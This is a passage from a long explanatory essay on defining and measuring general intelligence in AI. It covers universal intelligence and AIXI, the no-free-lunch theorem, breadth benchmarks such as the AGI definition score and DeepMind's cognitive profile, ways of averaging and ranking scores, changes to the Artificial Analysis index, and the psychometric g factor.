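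The defence is that these machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would barely change the ranking of highly capable agents, and Leike and Hutter agree that their own bad machines "should be considered unnatural". But "natural" is hard to define. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to derive a stable set of weights for the machines from how readily each simulates the others, but no such set exists. Another proposal is to allow only machines with short translators to and from a standard one. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), repeats the objection that this "just pushes the choice" back to the standard machine. Requiring short translators may also fail to exclude the bad machines. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a trap machine that keeps AIXI obeying a rule whenever the expected reward for doing so exceeds 1% of the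 maximum needs at most 7 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The translator in the other direction is longer, but much of the added length is the description of the rule, which can be simple.

The theorems show that mathematics alone is not enough to pick out the reasonable machines, but they do not show that reasonable machines disagree much in practice.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

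The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, rules out giving every environment equal weight, although that may seem the neutral choice for a finite set of environments if no unequal weighting is privileged. The theorem concerns methods that search a finite set of options for good ones. If every possible way of assigning values from a finite list to the options counts equally, any two methods that never try the same option twice will produce each possible sequence of values equally often, after any number of tries. Their average performance is therefore identical.

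An example with three boxes shows why. Each box either contains a prize or is empty, which gives eight arrangements, and a player may open two boxes. If all eight arrangements are equally likely, the player learns nothing about the other boxes by opening the first. Whichever box the player opens second has an even chance of holding a prize, as the first did, so every strategy finds one prize on average.

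Now suppose that the first and third boxes always match, which leaves four arrangements. A player who opens the first box, then the third if the first held a prize and the second if it didn't, finds 1.25 prizes on average. A player who does the reverse finds 0.75, so learning helps once the arrangements have some structure.

Hibbard proved a version for agents that interact with their surroundings. His environments are finite-state machines that never repeat a state, and all machines of the same size have equal weight. Every agent then gets the same score, which is the average of the possible rewards. Hibbard argues that the no-repeat condition is realistic because the second law of thermodynamics implies that the physical universe never exactly repeats itself. The equal weighting is unrealistic because it means the past provides no information about the future, whereas in our world unsupported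 objects keep falling and winter follows autumn.

The theorem therefore does not refute universal intelligence, whose weights are far from equal. But it implies that one agent can be more capable than another only relative to weights that favour some environments over others, and that those weights need justification. Hibbard doubts Legg and Hutter's justification because Occam's razor favours short programs as answers, whereas the programs here are questions. Longer programs pose harder questions, which arguably deserve more weight. He proposes writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, and setting lower and upper limits on program length. Similar actions would then tend to have similar results, as they do in the physical world.

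### AIXI and why nobody can compute the score

Hutter defined AIXI in 2000, before the intelligence measure existed. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as one it might be in, with the weights 2^(−*K*) as its initial degrees of belief. After each observation, it lowers its belief in environments that made the observation unlikely and rules out those that made it impossible. It then takes the action with the highest expected future reward across the remaining environments. In the example with three environments, an observation that cannot occur in A would leave B and C with probabilities of two thirds and one third.

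No computer can run AIXI or calculate an exact universal intelligence score, because no general method exists for finding *K*. Suppose someone has a 100-bit program that simulates an environment. To show that *K* is 100, they would have to rule out every shorter program. However long they wait, some of those will still be running, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can always tell whether a program will eventually stop. A working program therefore puts an upper limit on *K*, but usually nobody can prove that it is the shortest.

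An optimiser doesn't need to reach the maximum of a score, and Leike and Hutter show that ordinary programs can get as close to AIXI's score as one likes. Since rewards in the distant future must count for very little, a program could store AIXI's choices for enough of the early turns in a table and act arbitrarily after that. Legg and Hutter say they do not care how an agent works inside, even in cases like this that may seem like cheating, because an agent with a very high score does well in a huge range of situations by definition. The table only proves that such a program exists. It would be absurdly large, and filling it in would require knowing what AIXI would do.

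### Sampling environments at random

Legg and Veness turned the formula into a test that a computer can run, called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They generate programs at random, one bit at a time, instead of finding the shortest program for each environment. The chance of drawing a given program halves with each additional bit, so short programs turn up more often without explicit weighting. The score is the agent's average reward over the sample. This takes far less computation than finding the shortest programs. The C-test, an earlier test based on the same theory, had to run more than two trillion programs to establish the complexity of a single 15-symbol program.

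Legg and Veness chose BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, as their reference machine and added a ninth symbol that produces random values. They discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a turn, since a program that runs too long is as useless in practice as one that never stops. Rewards ranged from −100 to +100. They ran each program twice, once with the signs of the rewards reversed, so that an agent that acts at random scores zero.

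They tested six kinds of agent, with 10,000 sampled programs per test for all but the most expensive one. At 100,000 turns per environment, the scores rose in the order that they had expected:

1. an agent that acts at random;
2. one that favours the action with the best average reward so far and ignores its observations;
3. three increasingly sophisticated versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each situation;
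4. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI.

MC-AIXI's score also rose consistently when it could plan more, as one would hope from a measure of ability. With fewer turns per environment, all the scores fell, and MC-AIXI dropped in the ranking because it learns slowly. The ranking therefore depends on how much time the test allows for learning, as well as on the reference machine.

Legg and Veness also varied the machine by changing the number of symbols from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, and by swapping the positions of the observation and the reward. The results were qualitatively the same, which is mild evidence that dependence on the machine is less of a problem in practice than in theory. But all of these machines were versions of BF, and Legg and Veness describe their result as a single data point. The agents also ranked as expected, but this is weak evidence of construct validity, since many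 tests would put a random agent last and a sophisticated learner first.

An experiment by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues raises more doubt about validity. According to Legg and Veness, it tested people and a simple Q-learning program in abstract environments with 3, 6 or 9 states, and the people did no better than the program. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments' simple random structure suited algorithms better than humans. If so, a test designed not to favour humans may leave out most of what they are good at. Alternatively, human ability may be less general than it seems.

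### Whether any intelligence is general

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, holds the second view. In December 2025, as he was leaving Meta, he called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". Elon Musk sided with Hassabis, saying "Demis is right", according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*.

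Hassabis argues that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would act well in all computable environments. A general intelligence only has to be able to learn any computable task, given enough time, memory and data. Hassabis thinks human brains meet this condition, at least approximately.

In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors answered him in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), denying that humans are either universal or general. They say that people excel at the tasks that mattered for survival and mistake that range for generality because they cannot see their own blind spots. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen. He is widely regarded as the best chess player in history, but a program that plays far better is now fairly easy to write. They add that even if the brain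 could in principle compute anything, real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

The two sides disagree less about human abilities than about which assumptions to use when judging them. Hassabis asks what a brain could eventually learn with unlimited resources. That standard does not help to compare systems, because most ordinary computers would also count as general, given the right learning program. Goldfeder and colleagues keep the limits on resources but count every possible function as a task. Almost all of those functions have no pattern that any agent could learn, so failing at them is weak evidence that humans are specialised in a sense that matters. The chess example is better evidence, because chess has plenty of structure and machines exploit it far better than people do.

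Goldfeder and colleagues also reject Legg and Hutter's definition as "not feasible". They cite the no-free-lunch theorem and argue that a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. Neither argument defeats the formula. The theorem requires all environments to have equal weight, and the formula does not weight them equally. As Hibbard notes, on any reference machine a finite number of environments determines all but a tiny part of the score. An agent could therefore score well while ignoring nearly all the others. A measure can also rank systems that cannot reach its maximum.

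Another complaint is that the definition emphasises ability over adaptability. This is only partly fair, because the formula favours quick learners by counting the reward an agent earns while it is still learning. Goldfeder and colleagues would instead measure how quickly an agent adapts to new tasks, an idea close to the AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. They would also include only important tasks, so somebody would again have to decide which tasks are important.

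Their objection that a definition needs a workable test is harder to answer. AIQ can rank simple learning programs, but it measures performance in random BF programs, and nobody has shown that this predicts performance on the problems people want AI to solve. Legg and Veness themselves describe how the choice of reference machine would steer development. If it resembled Lisp, a programming language built around lists, environments that can be described compactly using lists would carry more weight, so a developer would raise the score fastest by making the agent better at handling lists.

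Legg and Hutter's formula defines a specific quantity to optimise only after someone has chosen the reference machine. Legg and Veness suggest that a complex machine modelled on the real world could weight each challenge by how likely an agent is to meet it, but it would be far harder to build. Developers of practical benchmarks instead start from real tasks and set the weights by hand.

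## Breadth benchmarks: which tasks go in and how the results are averaged

A breadth benchmark is a benchmark, or a set of them, that covers many fields and that people read as a measure of general ability. Its builders replace Legg and Hutter's infinite sum with a short list. They choose some tasks, score a system on each one, give each score a weight and average the results:

*S* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

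Here *s*₁ is the score on the first task, *w*₁ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. A system that scores 90, 60 and 30 on three equally weighted tests gets 60. If the first test has half the weight and the others a quarter each, the same system gets 67.5. This number is easy to compute, unlike universal intelligence, but it depends on people's choices, such as which tasks to include and how to weight them.

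### Choosing the tasks

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no finite collection of tasks can stand for general ability. The title comes from a Sesame Street storybook in which Grover visits a museum that claims to show everything in the world. Its rooms have arbitrary themes, such as carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

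Raji and colleagues apply the comparison to GLUE and ImageNet, two benchmarks that researchers treated as measures of general progress. GLUE is a set of English-language tests. Its builders informally asked colleagues to suggest tasks and received 30 suggestions. They dropped some for practical reasons, such as licensing problems or scores that were already too high. Four of the remaining tasks tested inference between sentences, and none systematically tested skills such as handling negation. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words that linguists had built for another purpose. About 45% of ImageNet's images came from the United States, 1% from China and 1.2% from India.

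Raji and colleagues conclude that adding more tasks would not help, and that benchmarks should test concrete, well-defined tasks instead. They discuss only claims about general vision or general language understanding, not artificial general intelligence (AGI). But if a few convenient tasks cannot represent all of language, they are even less likely to represent all problem solving.

*Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about language models. It accepts that a score often predicts performance on similar tests, but argues that benchmarks cannot describe broader abilities "even when aggregated". One of its examples is an Air Canada chatbot that promised a customer a discount the airline did not offer, which a Canadian court made the airline honour. Saxon and colleagues presume that the chatbot used one of OpenAI's GPT models, which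 had excellent scores on general benchmarks at the time, and doubt that any general benchmark would have predicted the mistake.

Saxon and colleagues would have experts in each field write down the rules a system must follow and then generate new test cases from those rules. For an airline, a second language model could play an angry traveller or a customer trying to trick the chatbot into a discount. These tests would help a company decide whether to use a system for one job, but not compare systems across all jobs, an aim they explicitly want to abandon for deployment decisions. The chatbot example is also weaker evidence against averages than it may seem, because a general score estimates how often a system succeeds over many tasks, and one failure does not contradict that estimate.

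Roitblat (2025) argues in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that passing a test does not prove a system is generally intelligent. Inferring general intelligence from a pass because a generally intelligent system would pass is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Roitblat imagines a developer who generates all the likely puzzles for a reasoning test and pays people to solve them in advance. The finished system would pass by reporting their solutions.

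A pass can be evidence of general ability, although Roitblat is right that it isn't proof. The less often a system without general ability would pass, the stronger the evidence. Suppose a generally able system passes either of two tests 90% of the time, while a system that relies on prepared answers passes the public test 80% of the time and the private test 10% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds in favour of general ability by about 1.1 (0.9/0.8) on the public test and by 9 (0.9/0.1) on the private test.

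He also objects that benchmark questions have known answers, so no benchmark can test whether a system will produce a new insight. This is true of exams, but AlphaEvolve's evaluators could score constructions that no mathematician had found, because checking a construction does not require knowing the best one in advance.

### How well builders justify their choices

Raji and colleagues examined two benchmarks in detail. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models, selected from 46,114 papers from leading conferences. A team of 29 experts recorded how each benchmark defined its subject, chose its tasks and scored the answers.

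Of the papers, 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a reader cannot tell whether a lead is due to chance. On a test of 200 independent questions, a score of 70% has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points, so a two-point lead is weak evidence that one system is better.

Builders of 12.3% of the benchmarks used only material that was easy to obtain, while 7.0% relied entirely on random sampling from a defined set of tasks. Easily obtained material can mislead in ways that are hard to notice. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition for school students that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score does not show that a model can handle large numbers.

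These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A paper also counted as presenting evidence regardless of the evidence's quality, so the share of benchmarks with well-established validity may be lower than 53.4%. Averaging many such benchmarks partly cancels random errors, but if most of the tests reward familiarity with exam questions, the average will too.

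### Sampling instead of listing

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines a model's generality as its expected performance on a task drawn from a distribution *Q*, which assigns a probability to every task that might come up. The set of tasks can be infinite, but evaluators need only a diverse and representative sample at the time of the test, and they can draw a new one as needs change. Opinion polls rely on similar reasoning. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters estimates a party's support to within about three points, whether the country has one million voters or a hundred million. With this approach, evaluators don't have to settle what intelligence is or draw up a permanent list of its components.

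This answers the objection that every benchmark is finite, but not the objection that the choice of tasks is arbitrary, because sampling works only if the population is known. A company can sample from the requests its own staff make, which gives *Q* a clear meaning. There is no such record for general ability, so somebody has to decide how probable each kind of task is, and this decision affects the ranking just as the choice of reference machine does in universal intelligence.

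Dhar and colleagues also warn against relying on the average alone. Two systems can each succeed on half the tasks, one failing only on the hardest and the other only on the easiest, yet behave very differently if the mix of tasks changes. Dhar and colleagues therefore plot success against difficulty and measure how widely the successes spread along the difficulty scale. They count a smaller spread as greater generality because it makes the system's performance easier to predict.

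That measure cannot replace the average, because a developer who optimised it alone would make the system worse. By its formula, a system that solves every task up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder has a generality of about 1.2. One that solves every task up to difficulty 10 has a generality of only about 0.11, although it can do everything the first can and more.

### A list of abilities taken from psychology

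Even if general ability has no natural list of tasks, it may have a natural list of component abilities. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, they take their list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities based on more than a century of statistical work on human test results. Many intelligence tests follow this theory.

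From this theory they derive ten domains, each worth 10 points. A system that can do every task in every domain scores 100%, which they equate with AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
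| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The zeros for memory storage mean that neither model could learn something in one conversation and reliably remember it in a later one. Users can work around this by putting a lot of text into a single conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they make systems look more general than they are.

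The total rose by 30 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5, doubling in about two years, but not all of the gain came from better thinking. Ten of those points came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero because the tested version could not handle images or sound. Another two came from visual and cross-modal memory tasks.

The theory supplies the domains but not their weights. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally to favour breadth, but acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable. GPT-5's score would fall to 52% if memory storage were counted twice, and rise to 66% if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics were. The weights within domains can also look odd, since planning is worth one point, the same as drawing circles quickly with a computer mouse.

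A classification of human abilities may not suit machines. Roitblat points out that a human intelligence test assumes a human test-taker. Vocabulary is a useful sign of a child's intelligence because children learn words through experience, whereas a model's designers determine its vocabulary. Practice also makes scores harder to interpret. He cites a College Board figure that 20 hours of practice on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, raises scores by 115 points, and language models have had access to far more practice material than any student.

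The AGI score is also hard to optimise directly. It is based on task descriptions with examples, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to judge by hand, using the best tests available, whether a system can do each task. They argue that this will make the definition last longer than a fixed set of questions, which developers could train on. But the score fails two of Wei's conditions, because checking is slow and different graders may reach different totals.

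### DeepMind's profile

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published its own framework, which also starts from human psychology. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, whose co-authors include Shane Legg, argue that earlier attempts neither cover all of human cognition nor compare systems properly with people. They name Hendrycks and colleagues' definition as an example. Their own list has eight basic faculties:

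- perception
- generation, which covers speech, text and movement
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

Both teams of specialists draw on much the same research and list ten categories, but the categories differ. Speed is a tenth of the AGI score, while Burnell and colleagues leave it out because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Social cognition is one of Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties, but its closest equivalent in the AGI score, working out what other people believe, is worth only two points out of 100. Some of these differences are only in grouping, but grouping affects the total when each group has equal weight.

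Burnell and colleagues propose a three-stage test. Evaluators first give a system many private tasks for each faculty. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those adults that the system outperforms on each faculty.

The result is a profile of ten percentiles, with no overall score. For example, a system might outperform 95% of people at reasoning but 20% at learning. So far, Burnell and colleagues have plotted profiles only for three hypothetical systems. They judge existing benchmarks insufficient, with large gaps in several faculties. The accompanying announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

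With a profile, evaluators don't have to weigh reasoning against learning, but they still have to combine many tasks into one score for each faculty, and Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that there are many ways to do this. Percentiles also lose information at the top, since two systems that outperform everyone in the sample would get the same percentile even if one were far better.

Ten numbers are too many for a developer who wants a target to optimise, because the profile alone doesn't determine whether to keep a change that improves reasoning but weakens memory. One solution is to require a minimum level on every faculty. Burnell and colleagues, for example, discuss beating the median person on all ten as a milestone. A developer pursuing it would work on whichever faculty was furthest below the median. In effect, this turns the profile back into a single number, the lowest of the ten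 percentiles.

### Putting different tests on one scale

Before averaging, builders have to express every result in comparable units, and percentages may not be comparable across tests. Raji and colleagues quote the machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who points out that 80% accuracy may be enough for classifying irises, while someone deciding whether to eat a wild mushroom may need 99% or better. A five-point improvement could be trivial in one test and vital in the other, but both would raise the average by the same amount.

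Tests with widely spread scores also have more influence than their official weight suggests. If leading models score between 88% and 93% on one test and between 10% and 60% on another, differences in their equally weighted averages will mostly come from the second test, because its range of scores is ten times as wide.

Some tests do not produce percentages. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used average from a company that tests AI models, includes an office-work test that yields Elo ratings, which were invented for chess and show how well a competitor does in head-to-head comparisons. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps an online breakdown of the index, gives the conversion as (Elo − 500) / 2,000, with results below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. The conversion acts as a second, less visible weight, because it affects how much an Elo gain raises the average. A gain of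 100 Elo points is worth five points out of 100 on that test, but it would be worth ten if the range ran from 1,000 to 2,000 instead of 500 to 2,500.

Benchmark designers must also decide what counts as the system. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole product, including its tools and the harness around the model, because people use it in that form. They concede that the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on its harness, as though a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

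### Arithmetic and geometric means

The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, lets strength in one area make up fully for weakness in another. Suppose one system scores 60 on reasoning and 60 on memory, and another scores 100 and 20. Both have an arithmetic mean of 60. The geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product, is 60 for the balanced system and about 45 for the uneven one.

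Which mean is appropriate depends on how the tasks use the abilities. A balanced system might score 0.6 on both reasoning and memory, and an uneven one 1.0 on one and 0.2 on the other. If half of a user's tasks need only reasoning and the other half only memory, both systems will succeed on 60% of them, as the arithmetic mean predicts. If every task needs both abilities, and the scores are independent chances of success, the balanced system will succeed on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of tasks and the uneven one on 1.0 × 0.2 = 20%. The geometric mean ranks the systems correctly in this second case, while the arithmetic mean rates them equal. Real work contains both kinds of task in unknown proportions.

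The choice of mean also changes what a developer will do to raise the score. If the uneven system goes from 100 and 20 to 90 and 30, its arithmetic mean stays at 60, so a developer optimising that mean has no reason to make the change. The geometric mean rises from about 45 to 52.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their total score can hide a serious weakness. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, but their score adds up ten domains, so high scores in some can offset a low score in another. A system could score 90% overall and zero on memory storage, for example, which they describe as a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing all ten domain scores alongside the total.

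Days after the AGI score appeared, in October 2025, Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed a stricter way to combine the ten domains. He uses a family of averages called generalised means:

AGI*ₚ* = ((*s*₁*ᵖ* + *s*₂*ᵖ* + … + *s*ₙ*ᵖ*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

The lower *p* is, the less a strength can offset a weakness. The formula gives the arithmetic mean at *p* = 1, the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the harmonic mean at *p* = −1. For scores of 100 and 20, these are 60, about 45 and about 33. As *p* falls further, the result approaches 20, the lower of the two scores. Fourati calculates the mean for every *p* from −1 to 1 and uses the average of these means as the final score.

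| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| *p* = −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Fourati's combined score | 7 | 24 |

Fourati uses 58% for GPT-5, where Hendrycks and colleagues' table has 57%, but this difference hardly matters. The steep drop further down matters because the same ten judgements can place GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI or less than a quarter of the way, depending on how they are averaged.

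The lower figures for GPT-5 depend heavily on how zeros are handled. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, and GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks. For Hendrycks and colleagues' 57% profile, this gives a geometric mean of about 15. Replacing the zero with 1% of full marks would raise that mean to about 39, and Fourati's combined score from 24 to about 36. The exact figure of 24 means little, because nobody could measure the difference between a millionth and a hundredth of full marks on a memory test that people grade by hand.

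The stricter averages would also lead developers to concentrate on their models' lowest scores. Fourati considers a future model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% on memory storage. On the 57% profile, that change would raise the arithmetic mean by three points, to 60, and the geometric mean from about 15 to 54. The larger increase is sensible if memory is the bottleneck, but it also gives developers a strong incentive to find the easiest way to get any score above zero on the memory test.

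Fourati supports his measure by noting that variants of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of difficult visual puzzles, and that these scores are closer to GPT-5's 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests have no common scale. A harder or easier set of puzzles would have produced a different match.

Fourati's second example, which has no zero scores, uses 17 benchmark results that Google DeepMind published when it released Gemini 3 Pro in 2025. Gemini 3 Pro comes first by every average, but the order of two of its rivals depends on which average is used. The arithmetic means are about 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 56.5 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the geometric means are about 39.7 and 42.3. Most of the reversal comes from one test of understanding computer screens, on which GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored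 36.2%. Either order can be justified, depending on how much a severe weakness should count.

### Combining rankings instead of scores

Builders could avoid the problem of incompatible scales by using only each test's ranking of the models. But combining these rankings raises an old difficulty in voting theory, with tests corresponding to voters and models to candidates.

Suppose three tests rank models A, B and C as follows:

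| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A | B | C |
| Coding | B | C | A |
| Writing | C | A | B |

A beats B on two of the three tests, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Deciding by majority therefore produces a circle with no best model. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of circle in 1785.

Averaging each model's positions always produces an overall result, though in this case it is a three-way tie. However, the order of two models can depend on which others are included. For example, if three tests rank the models A, B, C and two others rank them B, C, A, then A's average position is 1.8 and B's is 1.6, so B wins. If C, which came last overall, is removed, A's average becomes 1.4 because it beats B on three of the five tests. B's average is still 1.6, so A now wins, although neither model has changed. On a public leaderboard built this way, a company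 could change which of two rivals ranks higher by entering or withdrawing a weak model.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no cleverer method escapes all such faults. His theorem applies when there are at least three candidates and the method uses only rankings. No method can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete and consistent ranking whatever the individual rankings are.
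- If every test places A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- Whether A finishes above B depends only on how the tests order A and B.
- No single test decides the result regardless of the others.

Majority voting violates the first condition, and average position the third. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024), a paper on comparing optimisation methods, observes that established benchmarking schemes usually still aim for one complete ranking.

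Arrow's theorem does not apply to methods that use the sizes of the scores. With an arithmetic mean of fixed scores, adding or removing model C cannot change the order of models A and B. But the benchmark's builders then have to decide how many points on one test are worth a point on another, which rankings were meant to avoid. They can also escape the theorem by giving up a complete ranking and placing A above B only when A does at least as well on every test. The more varied the tests are, however, the fewer pairs of models this method will rank.

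Variety also causes the problem with rankings. Removing model C can reverse the order of A and B only if some tests rank the models differently, and a broad benchmark is more likely to include such tests. *Beyond Arrow* (2026), a paper on benchmarks with several criteria, cites a 2024 paper by Zhang and Hardt on this tension, *Inherent trade-offs between diversity and stability in multi-task benchmarks*. How often reversals happen in practice depends on how strongly results on different tests correlate.

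### When the basket changes

Tests in a breadth benchmark also have to be replaced when they become too easy, and each replacement changes what the score measures. Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index several times in 2026.

Version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, released early in 2026, averaged ten benchmarks, three of them new. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ranked first with 51, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. On 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1.1, a minor update that improved the grading and raised scores slightly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked first at that point, with 63.

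Larger changes followed in September. In version 4.2, Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond, a science test that top models had saturated. It added one test of office work and one of reading long documents, and gave more weight to private questions. In version 4.3, it replaced a test that takes place in a bank with one of automating business tasks, and moved to a newer edition of a test in which models use a computer's command line. Claude Opus 5 now scored 51, and two other models tied for first place with 53.

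Claude Opus 5's score therefore fell 12 points in about a month. The score of 51 was for its maximum effort setting, so a weaker setting can't explain the drop. The new set of tests was harder. Replacing a few tests can cause a drop this large. For example, if a model scores 90 on two of ten equally weighted tests, replacing those two with tests on which it scores 30 lowers its average by 12 points.

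Claude Opus 5 ended up with a score of 51, by coincidence the same score GPT-5.2 had received at the start of the year. The two scores come from different tests, so they do not show that the models are equally capable. Raschka similarly warns that scores from different versions of the index may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

The revisions were justified because they removed saturated material and made the index harder to train on. The index has since reached version 5.0.1, with nine evaluations. Artificial Analysis describes it as a more useful summary for comparing language models than any other metric, but cautions that it may not suit every use. A fresh set of tests helps when comparing models on the same day, but it makes progress over a year harder to measure because a model's score can fall while the model stays the same.

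Testers can partly solve this by running older models on each new version, which keeps the comparison fair but is expensive and may become impossible when a company withdraws a model. Epoch AI's ECI instead links the results of different tests statistically, using models that were run on some of the same tests. New versions also create a difficulty for developers who optimise the Artificial Analysis index itself, because the tasks they should improve at to raise the score most effectively changed between August and September, when Artificial Analysis chose different tests and weights.

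## Whether one ability lies behind many scores

The choice of tests and weights would matter less if all the tests measured much the same thing. Almost any mix of them would then rank models in the same order, and the first premise, that general ability is one quantity, would be largely true. Psychologists have argued about the same question in humans since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They call this pattern, in which scores on every pair of tests have a positive correlation, the positive manifold. Correlations run from −1 to 1, where 0 means two sets of scores have no linear relation and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly.

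Spearman attributed the pattern to a general factor, which he called *g*, a single statistical variable that accounts for much of what scores on different tests have in common. Researchers now look for a general factor in AI benchmark scores, with models in place of people.

### How to extract a general factor

Suppose that many models take three benchmarks, and that every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.8. An analyst first rescales the scores so that each benchmark has a variance, or spread, of 1, which makes the total variance 3. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from model to model, under the rule that the squares of the weights add up to 1. The benchmarks in this example are interchangeable, so the weights are equal, at 1/√3 each. To get the variance of the weighted sum, the analyst adds the three variances to the correlations,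 counting each pair twice, and divides by three:

(3 + 6 × 0.8) / 3 = 2.6

The first component has an eigenvalue of 2.6, which is 87% of the total variance, so a single number per model preserves most of the information in the three scores. The other two components have eigenvalues of 0.2 each. In general, when *n* tests all correlate at *r*, the first eigenvalue is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*.

Factor analysis is a related method that divides each score into a part shared with other tests and a part specific to that test, such as noise. In the example, one factor reproduces all the correlations if it accounts for 80% of the variance of each benchmark. The factor then explains 80% of the total variance and 100% of the shared variance. The same three benchmarks can yield 87%, 80% or 100%, so percentages from studies that use different methods are not directly comparable.

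The analyst must also decide how many components or factors to keep. Kaiser's rule is to keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1, since that is more variance than a single test contributes. Parallel analysis is usually stricter. The analyst generates random datasets with the same number of models and tests, and keeps a component only if its eigenvalue exceeds the corresponding eigenvalue in 95% of them.

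### Why a general factor does not prove a single ability

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical regularity, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes it. Few psychologists dispute the regularity. The first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in scores on a set of human tests, and *g* predicts job performance, education and health. Independently built sets of tests also yield general factors that correlate with one another above 0.95, as expected if they all measured the same capacity.

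However, tests can correlate without any common capacity, as Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916. Suppose each person has 1,000 independent skills, each test draws on 500 of them at random, and a person's score is the sum of the skills drawn. Any two tests will share about 250 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 250/500, or 0.5. With ten such tests, the first eigenvalue is about 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the first component accounts for about 55% of the variance, which is within the range found in human test data. Factor analysis would therefore find a strong general factor even though the skills are independent.

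Thomson's model also reproduces the agreement between independent sets of tests. The total scores on two different sets of ten tests would correlate at about 0.91, or about 0.95 with twenty tests in each set.

In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, mutualism, in which abilities start out separate but help one another grow. A child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, and reading enlarges the vocabulary. After some years, children who are ahead in one are usually ahead in the other, even if the two have no common cause.

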